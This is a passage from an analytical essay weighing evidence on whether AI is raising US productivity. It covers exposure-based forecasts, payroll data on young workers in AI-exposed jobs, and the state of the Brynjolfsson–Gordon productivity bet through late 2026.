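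In 2026 Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the essay, used a similar formula with Charles Jones and colleagues for three scenarios. The MIT Stone Center lists their results as TFP gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent over six years. The lowest works out to an annual rate close to Acemoglu's. In the highest scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and firms use it in 60 percent of the cases where it could help.

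### What exposure scores leave out

Acemoglu expects firms to find few tasks worth automating within ten years. He also argues that the early experiments covered easy tasks with clear measures of success, and that AI will save less on the harder ones that remain. Customer support fits his description of an easy task, since each chat ends with the problem solved or not and the company had many past chats to learn from. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, more than 80 percent of companies using generative AI reported no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

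But Acemoglu's inputs reflect AI at one point in time, and the technology has improved quickly. On a standard test of software engineering, the share of problems that AI could solve rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. Tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate when he chose his 23 percent may become practical to automate within ten years. That is a good reason to expect more than 0.66 percent, though it isn't enough to estimate how much more.

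Brynjolfsson's objection goes beyond the choice of inputs. In McKinsey's *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, he recalled a finance chief who planned to judge AI by how many jobs each department could cut. He replied that this was a very narrow measure, and that the bigger benefit comes when employees use AI to do new things outside their usual tasks. The formula is narrow in the same way, because it adds up savings on tasks that people already do and leaves out new products and faster research. An exposure score for factories in 1890 would have counted the machines that an electric motor could drive but missed the single-story assembly line, which produced most of the gain.

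He is right that the formula omits these things, but nobody knows how much firms will gain from reorganizing around AI, and the 20 percent speedup of innovation in *Machines of mind* is an assumption. The same omissions make his own forecast hard to test, because a supporter can explain disappointing growth by saying that firms are still reorganizing, that the new products have yet to arrive, or that the growth is silent. Acemoglu's forecast is more definite. It is also hard to confirm, because a gain of 0.07 points a year would be lost in the ordinary ups and downs of the data, but a sustained AI gain of one point a year would plainly refute it.

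Martin Baily, lead author of the 2023 essay, later took a more cautious line with other co-authors. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI resembles the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread and then had no further direct effect, a pure level effect. The dynamo was a general purpose technology, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The microscope made research itself more efficient. Baily and his colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, which supports the two channels in *Machines of mind*. But they give no forecast, because they see only "green shoots" of quantitative evidence, and they warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb such technologies.

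In their June 2025 draft, Baily, Byrne and colleagues point out that recent productivity growth already includes the fading benefits of earlier information technology, so generative AI has to replace those benefits before it can raise growth. If older technology contributes 0.5 percentage points to growth of 1.5 percent and that contribution falls to 0.2 points, the first 0.3 points from AI only keep growth at 1.5 percent. The projection in *Machines of mind* adds AI's whole contribution to a steady 1.5 percent, which assumes that no other source of growth fades.

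### Looking for effects in payroll data

Economists can also use exposure scores to look for effects that have already happened, by comparing occupations. This needs only a rough ranking of occupations from least to most exposed, whereas a forecast depends on how much AI saves on each task.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) make such a comparison in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, a large US payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by the Eloundou scores and divide them into five groups.

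Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay barely changed.

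The authors also used data on requests to Anthropic's model Claude to see how people use AI in each occupation. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to the AI, but not in those where they mainly work alongside it. This is the paper's best evidence that AI contributed to the decline, since the effects of a general slump in office hiring would not obviously differ between the two groups.

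There are several reasons for doubt, and the paper sets most of them out itself:

- **Education.** In a related comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After an adjustment for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap is 9 points and only marginally significant. A separate shock to graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, could explain the difference. So could AI itself, if it is best at what colleges teach.
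- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and began losing ground in mid-2020, well before ChatGPT. Of the roughly 30-point relative decline since that peak, about 13 points only reversed the boom. The other 17 took exposed jobs below their earlier position.
- **Other data.** In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap for 2022–2024 is 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparable ADP figure is 13.2 points.
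- **Remote work.** Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that the link with AI exposure weakens considerably once they account for remote work. It survives that adjustment in the ADP data.

Rising interest rates look like a weaker explanation, because adjusting for them leaves the 18-point estimate almost unchanged.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have become more careful as the gap has grown. In the November 2025 version, they led with a 16 percent decline after controls for shocks to individual firms, and wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models spread. In the 2026 version, they acknowledge the earlier trends and lead with the simpler comparison. They explain in a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the firm-level estimates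 still point the same way but have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. They call the results descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused.

I think this evidence makes a real decline in entry-level hiring likely. AI is one of several plausible causes, and its share of the decline is unknown.

The decline has not spread to the whole labor market. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that they saw no "widespread, economy-wide job displacement" associated with AI. Total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, relative to either older graduates or young people without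 degrees. This finding is compatible with the decline if many young people who would once have taken exposed jobs found other work. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent.

Payroll records show how many people a firm employs but not how much they produce. A firm that hires fewer junior programmers may be producing the same amount of software in fewer hours, which would raise labor productivity, or it may be producing less.

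## The bet with Robert Gordon and the productivity record since 2020

Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that productivity in US private nonfarm business, measured as output per hour, will grow by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. *The coming productivity growth* (July 2021) described the bet more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The two men registered it on Long Bets, a website for public predictions, and the loser will give $400 to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that it was "more of a reputational bet".

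### What each man expected

Brynjolfsson gave three reasons, only one of which was mainly about AI. He expected AI, which cloud computing was making widely available, to speed up discovery and raise productivity in fields from retailing to medicine. He also thought a wider group of technologies would soon raise productivity. The pandemic had pushed firms into remote work, telemedicine and online shopping within months, and there had been breakthroughs in renewable energy and messenger-RNA vaccines. Finally, he expected government spending and loose monetary policy to bring unemployment down to about 4 percent, which would raise wages and give firms more reason to save labor.

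He could therefore win the bet, and be largely right about why, even if AI contributed little.

Gordon argued that 1.8 percent was out of line with the historical record. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a February 2026 essay by another co-founder of Workhelix, gives Gordon's figure for the 2010s as 1.1 percent a year. Gordon granted that the pandemic's push toward digital work would help a little. In 2025 he told Marketplace that AI would raise productivity, but not the way electricity or computers had. He considered smartphones and apps minor compared with trucks replacing horses and airplanes replacing trains, and he doubted that AI could yet automate enough tasks to matter for the whole economy. He added that he would be happy to be surprised.

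The 1.8 percent threshold now looks less ambitious than it did in 2021. Reaching it from 1.1 percent would have required growth to rise by more than 60 percent. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth at 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. It puts the average since 1947 at 2.2 percent, so Brynjolfsson can win even if growth is below the postwar average.

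### The score

The bureau's figures of November 5, 2026 show productivity growing by 2.2 percent a year from the fourth quarter of 2019 through the third quarter of 2026, which puts Brynjolfsson well ahead in the bet.

At 2.2 percent a year, output per hour has risen by about 15.8 percent in 27 quarters. Ten years at 1.8 percent would raise it by 19.5 percent. For Gordon to win, output per hour can grow by no more than about 3.2 percent in the remaining 13 quarters, or just under 1 percent a year. Some possible outcomes are:

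| Growth for the rest of the decade, percent a year | Average for the whole decade |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (the rate so far) | 2.20 |
| 1.5 (the rate in 2007–2019) | 1.97 |
| 1.1 (Gordon's figure for the 2010s) | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 |

Gordon would narrowly lose even if growth returned to the rate he cited for the 2010s. He needs slower growth than that, which is possible, since his own figures for the whole economy show growth of 0.97 percent a year over 2006–2016. As of August 2026, fourteen forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning. That seems low given the arithmetic, but fourteen people are a small sample.

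The result depends slightly on how the two men read "from the first quarter of 2020". The calculation above counts growth during that quarter, so it starts from the level at the end of 2019. If they start from the first quarter's own level, the period is one quarter shorter and excludes that quarter's change. Gordon would then need growth below about 0.8 percent a year if output per hour was flat in that quarter. His threshold would be 0.3 points lower for each percent that output per hour fell in that quarter, or 0.3 points higher for each percent that it rose.

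Revisions could matter more. In its November release, the bureau incorporated new national accounts data and revised productivity back to 2021:

| Year | Earlier estimate of growth, percent | Revised estimate, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Together these changes raised the level of output per hour by about 0.3 percent, which lowered Gordon's threshold by about 0.1 percentage points. A much larger downward revision would put him back in contention. If average growth so far fell from 2.2 to about 1.95 percent, he could win if growth were 1.5 percent for the rest of the decade. The next revision, covering the third quarter of 2026, is due on December 8.

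### The claim about 2025

Brynjolfsson's February 2026 article in the *Financial Times* was headlined "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible". According to Ma, he based his estimate of 2.7 percent growth in 2025 on new job figures. The bureau had just cut its count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, which implied higher productivity if output was the same. Forecasters estimated that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter.

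The reasoning is sound, but the revision removed 403,000 jobs, roughly 0.3 percent of private-sector employment, so it could add only about 0.3 points to productivity growth. Fourth-quarter growth also turned out to be much weaker than in the GDP estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now reports that nonfarm business output grew at an annual rate of 1.0 percent in that quarter, and productivity at 1.2 percent.

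Official productivity growth for 2025 is 2.3 percent comparing annual averages and 2.4 percent from fourth quarter to fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson's estimate was therefore 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points too high by current data. Growth was still clearly above the 1.4 percent average he gave for the previous decade.

His timing is harder to defend. Productivity grew by 3.2 percent in 2024 and more slowly the next year, when he saw the harvest phase beginning. He had asked for several more periods of sustained growth before anyone declared a new trend. In the three quarters reported since then, productivity grew at an annual rate of about 2.3 percent. That is good evidence that growth remains above its pace in the 2010s, but it shows no further acceleration.

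### When the pickup began

Much of the faster growth came before generative AI was in wide use. The bureau's figures imply that output per hour grew by about 2.0 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2023, and by roughly 2.4 percent a year after that. Brynjolfsson was already ahead in the bet at the end of 2023, when ChatGPT was only a year old and few firms could have reorganized around it.

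The early years are hard to interpret because of the pandemic. When restaurants and hotels closed, for example, their workers dropped out of the average, and output per hour rose although nobody had become more productive. In an August essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Syverson, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson, considers the jump and subsequent fall in productivity during the pandemic mostly a measurement effect. He finds that after this effect unwound in mid-2022, productivity grew about 2.2 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent in the 2010s.

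Syverson thinks this timing makes it less likely that AI alone started the acceleration, because AI investment was still small relative to the economy when it began. Workers were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates during the recovery from the pandemic, which could have moved labor to more productive firms. He writes that AI may have begun to contribute later, and that it becomes a more plausible cause the longer the fast growth lasts. If growth stayed at 2.2 percent instead of 1.5 percent for a decade, GDP per person would end up about 7 percent higher. That gain would be substantial, but the acceleration would be smaller than the one the computer boom of 1995–2004 produced.

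Carollo and colleagues, economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, similarly conclude that the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. Their paper appeared in November 2026, though they did most of the analysis in June. They still think the technology is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, most of them yet to come. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise reports limited signs of a broad transformation in output and employment data, although financial markets have reacted strongly.

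Daniel Rock, the third author of the J-curve papers, suggested in a conversation quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that today's statistics probably reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up in them. This fits the dates better than any explanation based on chatbots, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Manufacturers that adopted AI early had made up little of their initial productivity loss by 2021. Software or advertising firms may have done better, but an effect large enough to explain the national pickup in productivity growth should be easier to find.

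### Which industries sped up

If AI caused the acceleration, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson tests this in his Economic Innovation Group essay. He multiplies each sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked to get the sector's contribution to national growth. He then compares how much that contribution changed from 2007–19 to 2019–25 with the share of the sector's firms that used AI in 2025, weighted by employment.

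Productivity growth accelerated more in sectors that used more AI, but the correlation is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because it used little AI but accelerated a lot. When Syverson leaves retail out, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. He rightly describes this as living dangerously, since dropping the one sector that contradicts a theory will nearly always make the theory look better. Retail may also support a different part of Brynjolfsson's 2021 case, since he expected the pandemic's shift to online shopping to raise productivity.

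Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City bulletin *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, also find that productivity grew faster in industries that use more AI. But AI use explains little of the change in how much each industry contributes to national productivity growth. Both can be true if some of the heaviest users are small, or were already growing quickly before they adopted AI. A few industries account for most of the productivity gain since late 2022, but a general purpose technology should eventually raise productivity across the economy.

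The most dramatic figures come from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that real output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.17 percent for the whole economy. Output per worker in the sector has grown by an average of 7.68 percent a year since 2010, so the latest growth was about six percentage points above that average.

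The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers but produces roughly 7 percent of real output, because its output per worker in these data is about four times the national average. An extra six percentage points of growth there could raise national growth by up to 0.4 points, more than half of the difference between 1.5 and 2.2 percent. The calculation covers a single year, and it probably overstates the effect because the sector's share of output is smaller at current prices.

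It is also unclear whether those gains come from using AI or from producing it. According to Carollo and colleagues, companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Data centers produce a great deal with expensive equipment and few employees, so a boom in computing services raises output per worker even if programmers work no faster. But Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, quoted by Ma, concludes that AI is already making a large contribution, because output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Falling employment does suggest that firms in the sector need fewer people for the same work, though Brown acknowledges that some of the earlier job cuts only reversed overhiring during the pandemic.

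### Investment counts toward the bet

The bet is about labor productivity, not TFP, so Gordon would lose even if the whole acceleration came from ordinary investment in equipment.

The Decoder raised a related objection to the *Financial Times* article, that GDP growth might come from spending on AI infrastructure rather than from productivity gains. This objection applies more strongly to GDP than to output per hour, because building a data center adds to both output and hours worked. The spending raises labor productivity only if the construction work produces more output per hour than the average job, or later, once the data center is in use.

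If capital earns a third of income, as in the earlier growth formula, capital per hour would have to grow about 2.1 points a year faster than before to account alone for the whole 0.7-point pickup in labor productivity growth. Syverson says in a footnote to his Economic Innovation Group essay that the patterns he describes also hold for TFP. If so, something besides investment in measured capital has improved.

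Frey cites a much bleaker figure, reporting that labor productivity grew by just 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025. It comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. But he links to the bank's data on TFP, so part of the gap between his figure and the headline one may be new capital. One year of adjusted data is also a weak guide to a trend, because economists have to estimate how hard firms are working their staff and machines. Still, the figure is a reason not to treat all of the growth in 2025 as better technology.

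### Harvest and investment at the same time

The J-curve theory makes the recent productivity figures harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson told Krugman (2025), in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, that measured productivity looks unusually high in the harvest phase. If that phase has begun, the true improvement is smaller than the official figures show.

But firms seem to be making a large new round of investment. Carollo and colleagues note that most companies still use AI lightly or not at all, while adoption and data center spending are rising quickly. Brynjolfsson wrote in February that a small group of "power users" hand over whole processes to AI agents. Companies that want to catch up will have to retrain staff and redesign work, and according to the J-curve theory, that effort should hold down official productivity figures.

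Official labor productivity growth is too low when uncounted investment grows faster than measured output, and too high when it grows more slowly. For example, firms' uncounted spending on AI training and reorganization might rise from 1 to 2 percent of measured output in a year when official productivity growth is 2.3 percent and hours don't change. True output would then grow by about 3.3 percent, one percentage point more than the official figure. Nobody measures this spending directly, but it seems very unlikely to be growing more slowly than the economy while AI adoption is accelerating.

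Brynjolfsson can avoid a contradiction if the harvest comes from older technology and the new investment is in generative AI, which is close to Rock's view. The two errors would then partly offset, and the official figure could be either too high or too low. But the 2025 figure would also be much less interesting, because growth from the machine learning of the 2010s is no evidence that generative AI has started to raise productivity.

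He had already argued in 2021, when he made the bet, that the economy was approaching the rising part of the J-curve. Syverson is more cautious about timing, and wrote in August 2026 that it was too early to know with much precision where the economy stands on the J-curve for AI.
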